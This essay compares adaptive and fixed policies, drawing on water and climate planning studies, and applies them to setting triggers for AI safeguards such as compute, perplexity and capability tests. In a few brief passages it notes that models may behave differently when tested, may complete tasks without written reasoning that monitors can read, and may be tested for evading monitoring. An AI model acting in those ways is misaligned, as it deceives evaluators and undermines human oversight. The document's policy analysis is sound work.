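*Robust Strategies for Abating Climate Change* (Lempert and Schlesinger, 2000) reports a comparison of an adaptive strategy with two fixed policies. The futures tested included some with large or abrupt climate changes and some in which new technology made emissions cuts very cheap. Each fixed policy did well where its assumptions were correct and failed badly where they were wrong. The adaptive strategy had better average results than either fixed policy unless planners could predict the future with about 95% accuracy. Lempert and Schlesinger do not find this surprising, since the adaptive strategy let planners correct mistakes.

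This is strong evidence against committing to a forecast but weaker evidence against a fixed robust action, because each of the two fixed policies was based on a particular view of the future and neither was designed to perform acceptably across all futures. A constant policy halfway between them might have been harder for the adaptive policy to beat.

Later work by the same group tested adaptive strategies with less reliable signals. Natural variation in the climate can hide a harmful trend until it is too late, or make a harmless fluctuation look like a trend. In most cases the strategies remained robust even when this variation was quite large. Lempert and Schlesinger also found that planners who cut emissions faster at the start could require stronger evidence before responding to signs of damage. A legislature that already requires basic safeguards could likewise set a higher threshold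 for requiring expensive ones.

A RAND study for a Californian water agency, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, included a much stronger fixed plan. The study examined the agency's 2005 plan, which relied on large increases in groundwater use and recycling and ignored climate change. The analysts tested the plan in 200 futures up to 2030 and counted it as a failure wherever its costs, including those of shortages, were at least 20% above the original best estimate. It failed in about 120 of them. These failures mostly required three conditions together: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it soaking into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than expected.

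The analysts then made the plan adaptive without changing its first steps. Every five years, the agency would compare projected supply with demand and take corrective action if the gap exceeded a set threshold. This cut the number of failures from about 120 to 30. A fixed plan that carried out every proposed improvement at once removed nearly all the failures, but it was the hardest to implement. The agency therefore chose an adaptive plan that invested early in recycling and in storing water from wet years. This plan failed in 25 futures.

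The fixed plan was therefore more robust by the agency's measure, and the case for adapting was that doing everything immediately would be difficult. RAND ranked the plans by difficulty because it had no better cost data, so the comparison cannot show whether avoiding the last 25 failures would have been worth the effort.

### Two ways to design a river plan

*Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support* (Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker, 2016) applied two planning methods to the Waas, an imaginary stretch of river based on a real branch of the Rhine. The model estimated deaths, flood damage and costs over 100 years, with 20 possible measures such as higher dikes, wider river channels and floating houses. The uncertainties included climate, land use and dike strength.

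To apply Robust Decision Making, the researchers first ran the model 5,000 times with no new measures. Flood damage exceeded 50 billion euros in 972 of the runs, and a combination of severe climate change and urban growth accounted for 91% of those. They then tested dikes and wider channels separately, combined the more promising measures and looked for remaining weaknesses. In the last round they made the plan adaptive, so that the government would first build dikes for a 1-in-500-year flood and raise them to a 1-in-1,000-year standard only if the river showed signs of severe climate change. The adaptive plan reduced costs, damage and deaths more than the fixed combinations had.

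For the pathways method, a search program generated 1,000 sequences of measures and ran each through 200 futures. It found 11 good pathways, none of which was better than another on every criterion. Some were nearly as effective as the most expensive pathways and much cheaper on average, but their costs varied more across futures. Finance ministries may dislike such unpredictable costs, even when an adaptive plan protects people from floods.

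| | Robust Decision Making | Pathways search |
|---|---|---|
| Plans tested | 14 | 1,000 |
| Model runs | 70,000 | 200,000 |
| Result | One adaptive plan | A map of 11 pathways |
| Signal for the next measure | A long-term change in the number of low-water days | A flood of a chosen size within the past five years |

Kwakkel and colleagues conclude that the methods complement each other. The pathways search covered far more plans, while Robust Decision Making showed which combinations of conditions cause failure and so helped the researchers choose a signpost. Their pathways responded only after a flood. That may be tolerable where floods of different sizes are fairly common, but a plan triggered by a small disaster offers little protection if the first disaster may be large.

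The paper also describes a rule from earlier work by Hamarat and colleagues for deciding which parts of a plan should be adaptive. Planners list the combinations of conditions in which a plan fails. They take a fixed action now to deal with any uncertain factor that appears in every combination, and they monitor and prepare a response to any factor that appears in only one. This rule helps planners choose between hedging and monitoring, a choice Haasnoot's method left open. For biological weapons, the rule would support DNA screening now if every scenario of a successful attack involved an attacker buying DNA from a supplier that did not check orders.

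### When flexibility did not pay

The clearest test of a flexible plan against a fixed robust one comes from a proposed dam for Mombasa, Kenya. Climate models consistently project that the region will become warmer, but they differ on whether it will become wetter or drier. In *Learning about climate change uncertainty enables flexible water infrastructure planning*, Fletcher, Lickley and Strzepek (2019) compared three designs for the dam. A small dam would hold 80 million cubic metres of water and cost $76.5 million. A large dam would hold 120 million cubic metres, enough to prevent serious shortages in every climate they considered, and cost $99.2 million. The flexible design started small, and engineers could raise it later for $49.6 million.

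Fletcher and colleagues estimated how much planners would be able to learn, whereas many earlier studies had assumed that flexibility was worth having or that planners would later have perfect information. They divided the century into 20-year periods and considered many possible changes in temperature and rainfall in each period. For every change, they calculated how an observer would revise the forecast by giving more weight to the climate models that had come closest. They then searched for the cheapest decision at each stage, taking account of what planners might still learn, and tested the resulting rules in 1,000 simulated climates. They repeated the analysis without discounting future costs, and again for a city that needed twice as much water and had to add a desalination plant to the large dam.

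| Case | Design chosen most often |
|---|---|
| Dam, with future costs discounted at 3% a year | Flexible, in 90% of simulations |
| Dam, with no discounting | Large fixed dam, in 80% |
| Desalination plant, with no discounting | Flexible, in more than 80% |

In the discounted dam case, planners who chose the flexible dam did not need to raise it in about 90% of simulations. Across three illustrative climates (dry, moderate and wet), the flexible dam had a maximum regret of $4 million, compared with $19 million for the large dam and $77 million for the small one. The small dam's regret came from water shortages in the dry climate, and the large dam's regret came from unneeded capacity in the wet climate.

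Without discounting, the large dam was usually the best choice, even though most futures did not require it. It provided 50% more capacity for only 30% more money, while building the small dam and raising it later cost more in total. Economies of scale were smaller for desalination plants, where a third more capacity cost 27% more, so flexibility was worthwhile even without discounting. Most of the flexible plant's advantage over a small plant came from a few very dry futures in which the small plant's total cost approached $400 million.

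The result for the dam depended on the long delay and on a choice about how to value the future, which climate research could not settle. At a 3% annual discount rate, $100 spent in 20 years counts as about $55 today, while $100 spent in two years counts as about $94. An AI law that postpones safeguards for a year or two therefore saves very little through discounting. The case for postponing them has to rest on the chance that they will prove unnecessary or that developers will find cheaper ones.

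Fletcher (2018), in *Learning and Flexibility for Water Supply Infrastructure Planning under Diverse Uncertainties*, studied planning problems in Mombasa, Melbourne and Riyadh. Flexible plans reduced expected costs by 9% to 28% across the three. These savings are useful, but much smaller than the difference between success and disaster that people sometimes have in mind when they recommend adaptive plans. The advantage varied with the technology, the discount rate, the value people placed on a reliable supply, and random variation that planners cannot reduce by learning.

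### If later governments do not follow the plan

The simulations above assume that policymakers always make a change when the evidence warrants it. In the Mombasa simulation, planners raise the dam whenever the rules require it, and no election, lawsuit or budget dispute stops them. If real governments are less reliable, the models overstate the value of waiting.

Webster (2008), in *Incorporating Path Dependency into Decision-Analytic Methods*, tested this objection for climate policy. Economic models had generally recommended little or no early reduction in emissions, because governments could impose stricter limits later if climate change turned out to be serious. In Webster's basic model, which had the same structure, a government chose a policy for 2010 to 2030, learned the truth about the economy, the climate and the damage, and then chose freely for the rest of the century. The best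 policy for 2010 to 2030 in this model was to do nothing.

Webster then made policies hard to change. One version of the model added a cost that grew with the size of the change in 2030. In another, chance partly determined the later policy, with policies close to the earlier one more likely. In both versions, even slight resistance to change made it worthwhile to act early, with a carbon price of $5 a ton in 2010. Resistance to change also reduced the value of knowing the truth from the start, from about $79 billion for a government that could later change course freely to less than half that where inertia alone determined the later policy.

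Early action was already close to worthwhile in the basic model, which may explain why so little resistance to policy change was needed to alter the result. The model put the probability of high climate damage at 18.5%, and early reductions would have become worthwhile at about 20% even if the government could change policy freely. Webster found that resistance to change generally favours a moderate first step rather than the strictest one, because a government may get stuck with a policy that is too strict as well as one that is too weak.

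In the worked example, suppose the test and its timing are good enough to give s = 0.99, but the legislature responds to only nine alarms in ten. The chance of timely safeguards falls to about 0.89, and the adaptive plan is cheaper only if the probability of danger is below about 0.25. With a fully reliable legislature, that threshold was 0.615, so the missed responses cancel the entire benefit of the better test.

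But a fixed action also needs reliable politicians. A later legislature may repeal the safeguards or stop enforcing them when nothing bad has happened for several years. If there is a 10% chance that early safeguards have lapsed by the time danger arrives, their expected cost in a dangerous future rises from 10 to 30. The adaptive plan, with the same imperfect legislature, then has the lower expected cost as long as the probability of danger is below about 0.69. The objection is strong only where starting a response is harder than keeping an existing rule in force. That is often plausible, because companies that have already installed safeguards have less reason to fight them than companies that would still have to install them.

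### The conditions that favour each approach

Taken together, the theory and the simulations suggest four things to check before choosing.

| Condition | Favours a fixed action now | Favours an adaptive plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | The harm is permanent, but the action is easy to undo | The action is permanent, but the harm is easy to repair |
| Speed of learning | Useful evidence will arrive too late to act on | Useful evidence will arrive at least one lead time before the harm |
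| Cost of early action | Low, or much lower than acting in stages | High, or with harmful side effects |
| Reliability of monitoring | Tests often miss the danger, or nobody acts on them | Tests rarely miss the danger, and a response follows |

These conditions interact. How good a test needs to be depends on whether people can repair the harm it misses, and even an excellent test may be inadequate for a permanent catastrophe. If early action imposes a small enough burden, none of the other conditions matters much, because there is little burden to avoid by waiting.

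AI policy combines decisions that differ greatly on these points, so a single law may need both approaches. Suppose developers can withdraw a model kept on their own servers at the first sign of misuse, which limits the harm from a missed alarm to 40 in the worked example. With s = 0.9, the adaptive plan has the lower expected loss up to a 57% probability of danger. For a model that anyone can download, where the harm stays at 200, that threshold falls to 26%. A legislator who puts the probability at 40% in both cases should therefore support a trigger for the hosted model and safeguards before release for the downloadable one.

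## What to monitor and where to set the trigger

A legislature that wants a trigger for hosted models has to decide what to measure and what value should set off the trigger. These choices largely determine how often the trigger fails to go off when there is a danger, and in the worked example such failures led to far larger losses than false alarms did.

### What makes a good signpost

A good signpost tracks the danger itself, can be measured reliably, changes early enough for officials to respond, and is hard for the people it affects to manipulate. Thames Barrier closures do well by these standards. Engineers can count them exactly, too many closures directly reduce the barrier's reliability, and the projections showed the need for higher walls upstream 27 years before the new deadline.

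Planners can find signposts by starting with the ways a plan could fail. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* cites Groves and colleagues (2014), who developed key indicators for water planning, as an example of combining Robust Decision Making with pathways. In RAND's study of the Inland Empire agency, for example, most failures involved the same three conditions, concerning rainfall, groundwater and imported supplies. The agency would learn more from monitoring those than from monitoring conditions that rarely made a difference.

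Signals that arrive early are often unreliable. Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen (2018) looked for signals in water management that would be both timely and reliable, which is hard because natural variation hides slow trends. If a quantity changes by b per year and also varies randomly from year to year with standard deviation σ, planners need roughly this many years of measurements to detect the trend:

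(12z²σ²/b²)^(1/3)

Here z is the number of standard errors by which the estimated trend must differ from zero before planners accept it. Suppose the sea rises by 3.6 mm a year and its annual average varies by 30 mm. With z = 2, detection takes about 15 years. With z = 3, planners raise fewer false alarms but wait almost 20 years. A river's highest flow varies much more relative to its trend. If it grows by 0.5% a year and varies by 25%, detection takes about 49 years even with z = 2, and a serious flood may well happen before then.

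AI developers choose how to train and test their models, so a signpost that works well when no policy depends on it may stop working once developers have a reason to avoid crossing the threshold. Water planners do not have this problem with sea level, because tying a law to it does not change how the sea behaves.

### Missed and false alarms

Suppose harmless models average 40 on a test and dangerous ones average 60. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so the groups overlap. Wherever the legislature sets the trigger, some dangerous models will score below it or some harmless ones will score above it, and usually both will happen.

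Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans (2019) proposed mapping trigger values to outcomes. The table does this for the invented test, using the costs from the earlier worked example (10 for acting now, 12 for late safeguards, 1 for testing and 200 for the harm from a missed danger). It assumes that the probability of danger is 20% and that developers always respond to an alarm in time.

| Trigger | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged | Expected cost |
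|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2% | 50% | 9.1 |
| 45 | 7% | 31% | 8.9 |
| 50 | 16% | 16% | 10.9 |
| 55 | 31% | 7% | 15.6 |
| 60 | 50% | 2% | 22.4 |

A trigger of 50 looks natural because it treats both errors equally, but it makes the adaptive plan more expensive than acting now. The plan is worthwhile only with a trigger between about 36 and 48. At the best value, c, moving the trigger slightly in either direction saves as much on one kind of error as it loses on the other:

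p(H − L)d(c) = (1 − p)Lh(c)

In this equation, d(c) and h(c) are the heights at c of the bell curves for dangerous and harmless models, and the other letters mean the same as before. The solution is about 43. A legislature that used it would have to tolerate false alarms for more than a third of harmless models, which would be hard to defend politically.

If the harm were ten times larger, the best trigger would fall to about 31. The test would then flag 80% of harmless models, so the adaptive plan would amount to a blanket requirement plus the cost of testing. The plan's expected cost would be about 12, and the legislature should require the safeguards now instead.

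Moving the trigger reduces one type of error only by increasing the other, whereas a better test reduces both. If the spread of scores were half as wide, a trigger of 50 would miss about 2% of dangerous models and flag about 2% of harmless ones. But if developers gamed the test by lowering dangerous models' scores five points without making the models safer, a trigger of 45 would miss 16% of them instead of 7%.

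### Candidate signposts for AI

People have proposed at least six signposts for AI, which become available at different times.

| Signpost | What it measures | When the figure is available |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | How many arithmetic operations go into training a model | Before training starts |
| Perplexity | How well a model predicts text | After the first stage of training |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Whether a model can carry out or assist specific harmful tasks | After training, usually before release |
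| Task length | How long a task, in human working time, a model can complete | After training, usually before release |
| AI's share of AI research | How much of a developer's research AI does | Continuously, but inside the company |
| Incidents | Actual harm and near misses | After something has gone wrong |

The earliest figures are generally the least closely connected to any particular danger. Incidents are the most closely connected, but they come last.

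### Training compute

Compute is an attractive signpost because developers can estimate it in advance and regulators can check it without knowing anything about biology or hacking. It also seemed to track ability. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) observed that laws in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China largely assumed that scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, would lead to more advanced abilities. Caputo warned that scaling up pretraining might be reaching its limits as companies turned to alternatives, such as letting models reason for longer before answering. Several laws nevertheless use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

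That threshold would now miss much of the frontier. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many used considerably fewer. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply in the same online thread suggests that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may have used more than 10²⁶.

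Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which have contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs. A fuller account in Chinese, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), adds that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies also need it to run experiments and generate training data. A limit on single training runs therefore does not cover much of the compute that drives progress.

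IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss highly capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside the scope of regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible than one that mainly burdened rivals.

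Lowering the compute threshold would help only for a short time. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years, and a threshold lowered from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would start to miss it too. The lower threshold would also cover more harmless models, especially those from less efficient developers.

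Outsiders have trouble noticing when a threshold has become outdated because companies usually keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish says that people had generally overestimated Anthropic's. Some international agreements would rely on monitoring large computing clusters, but backslashN points out that if frontier models need less compute than the negotiators assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon train dangerous models.

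A compute threshold can still help decide which developers must run more informative tests. But it has to be set low, because developers might never run those tests on a dangerous model that falls below it.

### Perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its perplexity is low if it gives high probabilities to the pieces that actually follow. For a text of N pieces, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct piece at position i:

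perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good answers.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki thinks modern AI's intelligence comes mainly from training a better predictor on a very large body of text, and that other methods mostly harness that intelligence. On this view, perplexity is a fairly direct measure of progress because it measures how well a model predicts text.

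机器之心 reports that Pachocki sees several practical advantages in perplexity. It summarises a broad range of abilities in one number and saturates more slowly than ordinary tests. It may signal abilities that nobody has yet thought to test. It can also be measured before reinforcement learning, which may carry its own risks. By OpenAI's published figures, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, while its latest models are below 0.8. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, links the successive drops to fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity and, most recently, results on open mathematical problems.

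Perplexity may also directly track the danger of models becoming harder to monitor. Developers read the reasoning that models write out before they answer to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes this monitoring less useful. Kaplan accepts the finding but replies that AI systems that monitor models will also improve as pretraining does.

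Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but has three objections to basing a limit on it. The first is that it doesn't measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table compares four OpenAI models on loss and on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
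| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A minimum loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, a considerably more capable model. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years later. A trigger based on perplexity could therefore have failed to fire throughout the introduction of reasoning models.

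In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a perplexity limit would leave uncontrolled. Ivanov predicted the Epoch index scores of 19 downloadable reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. If the result also holds for the leading companies' closed models, and Ivanov is not sure it does, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the rate of progress. Any fixed perplexity trigger would also correspond to a more capable model each year, as a compute threshold does.

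Kaplan's second objection is that developers could raise their loss at almost no commercial cost, because customers do not pay for low perplexity. Developers could change how they end pretraining or use a different training objective, and the finished model might be just as good after reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. They expect competent auditors to notice a trick this crude but worry about subtler ones. They would still welcome a perplexity limit on its own if a reasonable third party judged whether companies kept to it, though they think a lasting slowdown would eventually need other measures.

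The third objection concerns the response rather than the signpost. If developers may not improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a single badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. Kaplan offers some evidence that this shift could make matters worse, using scores from an automated test of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The scores fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent Claude models, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. The first two objections are better supported, and they are enough to rule out perplexity as the only trigger.

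Losses are also hard to compare across companies. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's measure, and Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 on Anthropic's. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that scores depend on the data and on how a company divides text into pieces, so the raw figures are almost useless for judging which model is better. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily solve this by testing every company's models on one shared dataset.

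Perplexity has recently started to fall much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written at the evaluation organisation METR, analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. One possible explanation is that AI has started to speed up AI research. A less dramatic one is that OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with its pretraining and then benefited from two years of accumulated research all at once (gw, 2026, *gw's Shortform*). Officials watching only the loss would have known that something important had changed, but not which explanation was right.

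Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model, such as the capability index. A developer could lower its score on that index only by selling a worse product or by deliberately misreporting the score, which auditors could detect more easily. But the index is not precise enough for an exact threshold. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.4 Pro a score of 158.6, with a range of 156.1 to 161.2, and GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7, with a range of 159.0 to 164.9. If a law set its trigger at 160, nobody could be sure which side of it either model was on. A law would also have to specify the tests and the conditions for running them, because Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 on Epoch AI's version of the index and 169.9 on Anthropic's.

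### Dangerous-capability tests

General measures show that models are improving, but not whether they can help someone build a weapon. Tests for specific dangerous abilities measure this more directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one design in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, and researchers compare the success rates of those with and without access to a model.

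Small trials of this kind can easily be inconclusive, as Anthropic found with its own biology tests. Suppose 6 of 20 novices succeed with a model and 2 of 20 succeed without it. The model appears to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 44 points, so the model may do nothing or may be extremely dangerous. Narrowing the margin to 10 points either way would require about 115 people in each group.

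Cheaper tests often consist of questions on a subject. They are useful at first but later stop distinguishing between models. Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. The same can happen to a test for dangerous capabilities. A low score on an easy test is reassuring, but once every new model scores high, the test no longer helps identify which ones are dangerous.

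*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, suggests pairing each tripwire, meaning an ability that should trigger strong safeguards, with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that people could, in principle, run and use for key decisions. For biological weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task of equal difficulty. Researchers could then design cheaper tests that any model capable of passing the limit eval would also pass. A model that failed those tests could be considered safe for the time being. If a model passed the limit eval, Karnofsky argues, people should assume the danger is real because no practical test could then show that the model was safe.

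Karnofsky's guideline was to select tripwires for dangers with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real chance of causing more than $100 billion. The safeguards also had to be difficult to implement, because people should adopt an easy measure that removes the risk at once instead of waiting for a trigger. He sketched six tripwires but did not appoint anyone to decide when a model had reached them, so the assessments below are matters of judgement.

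| Tripwire from 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Possibly reached for biological weapons. Developers added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule it out |
| Helping a state with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging chemical or biological weapons | Unclear |
| Making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective | Unclear |
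| Dramatically improving such a state's cyber operations | Probably reached, given the expert-level skills Stanciuc reports |
| Dramatically speeding up the discovery or use of valuable new software vulnerabilities | Probably reached, for the same reason |
| Automating AI research or dramatically accelerating it | Partly reached, since AI now does a large share of the work |

The word "dramatically" is vague, so without an agreed test, two people who accept the same facts can still disagree about whether a tripwire has been triggered. Karnofsky criticised company policies of the time for similar vagueness, such as OpenAI's reference to "meaningfully improved assistance", and hoped that limit evals would make the abilities more specific.

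A test score can also be too low, because the model may behave differently when it is being tested or because testers may not find the best way to use it. A trigger should therefore sit some distance below the score that would indicate real danger.

### Length of tasks completed

METR estimates the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by the time a human professional needs. A model with a "time horizon" of four hours at 50% reliability completes about half of the tasks that take people four hours. This measure is easy to understand and has no fixed maximum. It tracks general autonomy more than any specific danger, so it is most relevant to fears about AI that acts or does research without supervision.

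Benchmark results can differ greatly from results at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of AI time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If OpenAI's ratio applied generally, a trigger set at a benchmark time horizon of one month of work, or about 160 hours, would fire when models could reliably complete only about five hours of ordinary research work.

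That might be a false alarm or a welcome early warning, depending on the purpose of the trigger. Ordinary research is messy and relies on knowledge staff never write down, so it may understate what models could do in an attack with a clear goal. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict. The gap therefore changes over time, and a legislature could not correct for it by dividing the benchmark figure by 33.

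Measurement is getting harder as models improve, as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports for the abilities that matter to AI research. Long tasks are a particular problem because testers need to know how long people take to complete them. For a one-month task, someone has to pay several experts for a month each, and a newer model may be available by the time they finish.

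### AI's share of AI research

If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, progress could become too fast for people to supervise. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) argues that the share of development work done by AI deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

A trigger based on days of work by AI agents could fire simply because a company started to run more agents on unimportant tasks. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI counted 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work. *My picture of the present in AI*, written earlier that year, estimated that AI tools made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times at the start of 2026. The figures cover different months and kinds of work, but the gap suggests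 that a day of agent work still achieves much less than a day of human work.

A trigger based on the share of useful work done by AI would be better, but it would have to be quite low. If AI did a fraction *a* of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would run 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. That is twice as fast at 50%, ten times at 90% and twenty times at 95%. The last few percentage points therefore add more speed than all the earlier ones, and a trigger of 90% might leave officials very little time to respond.

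Even insiders find it difficult to establish how much AI has contributed to an advance. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines a sudden improvement that came with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and said that human research was responsible for the gains it could identify. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support in public because the details were sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information, which is probably the only practical way to check such a claim.

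Trends in test scores also cannot establish whether AI research has been automated. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. The writer suspects that both companies got a one-time boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, at different times. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI assistance with research, but agents were not good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's. A legislature that treated faster progress as proof of automated research might have raised a false alarm.

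### Incidents

Incidents are the most convincing evidence that a danger is real, and they can reveal problems nobody thought to test for. According to 机器之心, Kaplan links some recently reported cases of misaligned behaviour to faulty training environments, which gives developers something specific to fix. The Hugging Face incident exposed a weakness in the compute threshold that might otherwise have remained theoretical.

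A period without serious incidents is poor evidence of safety. Even if the chance of one were 5% every month, a year would pass without any 54% of the time. A trigger that fires only after an incident may also come too late, because the first incident may be a catastrophe. The Waas pathways that responded only after a flood had the same weakness.

Near misses are more common than accidents and therefore more informative, if companies report them. A company that fears penalties has a reason not to, and the number of reports can rise just because reporting has improved. Incidents are more useful for finding weaknesses in the other signposts than for deciding when safeguards should begin.

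### Combining signposts

Each signpost misses something, so a legislature could use several. Kaplan proposes tracking perplexity, the capability of finished models, and tests of whether models can evade monitoring. Kaplan also proposes tracking how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain in it.

The rule for combining tests matters as much as the choice of tests. Suppose two tests each miss 10% of dangerous models and flag 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If an alarm on either test is enough, the pair misses only 1% of dangerous models but flags 19% of harmless ones. If both alarms are required, the pair misses 19% of dangerous models and flags 1% of harmless ones. The first rule suits a biological-weapons law, because missing a dangerous model there does much more harm than a false alarm. Combining tests helps less if they share a weakness, for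 example because they use similar questions.

Testing every model in every way would be expensive, so regulators would probably test in stages. A compute threshold could determine which models need cheap tests, and the results of those could determine which need a limit eval. But misses accumulate across stages, because a dangerous model has to be flagged at every stage to set off the final alarm. If three stages each miss 5% of dangerous models independently, about 14% never set it off. The early stages therefore need low thresholds, even if that sends many harmless models on to the next test.

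## Whether AI gives enough warning to respond

A test that flags every dangerous model won't prevent harm if the safeguards come too late. Whether they come in time depends on how long they take to put in place and how quickly models approach the dangerous level. A new storm surge barrier in the Netherlands may take decades, but the sea usually rises slowly enough for planners to see the need decades ahead. AI developers can change software within days, but their models might go from harmless to dangerous within a year.

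### The parts of the lead time

The lead time starts when a model crosses the trigger, whether or not anyone has noticed. Someone then has to measure the model, the people concerned have to agree on what the result means, and a company or government has to decide to act. After that, engineers have to build and deploy the safeguard. The table gives an example of each step.

| Part | AI | Dutch flood defence |
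|---|---|---|
| Measuring | At least one to two weeks to evaluate one model | About 22 years to detect a rise of 2 mm a year |
| Agreeing | 13 months from the start of a speed-up at Anthropic to an outside report on it | Nine years from an expert warning in 2017 to research results due in 2026 |
| Deciding | More than three years for the European Union's AI Act | Five years for the dam that encloses the IJsselmeer |
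| Building | Eight months in the biological-weapons example (invented) | Five years for the same dam, after a nine-year wait |
| Bringing into use | Days on a developer's own servers, but never on copies that people have already downloaded | As soon as the work is complete |

The 22-year figure comes from the earlier formula for detecting a trend, with the same assumed year-to-year variation of 30 mm.

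An AI evaluation takes longer than the test runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators first learn how a new model behaves, then run it six times on each task, or about 1,000 times in all. The runs should take a day, but the software often breaks, and reviewers have to look for cheating and rescore the affected runs. METR also lacks the capacity to test every model, and in May 2026 it had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. A controlled trial with human novices takes longer still, because researchers have to recruit participants and wait for them to finish.

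Agreeing on whether a trigger has been met can take much longer than measuring. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress. It is met when capabilities improve, or the company expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR investigated this for several months with unusually deep access to the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that progress since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, which puts the trigger of 2 well inside the range.

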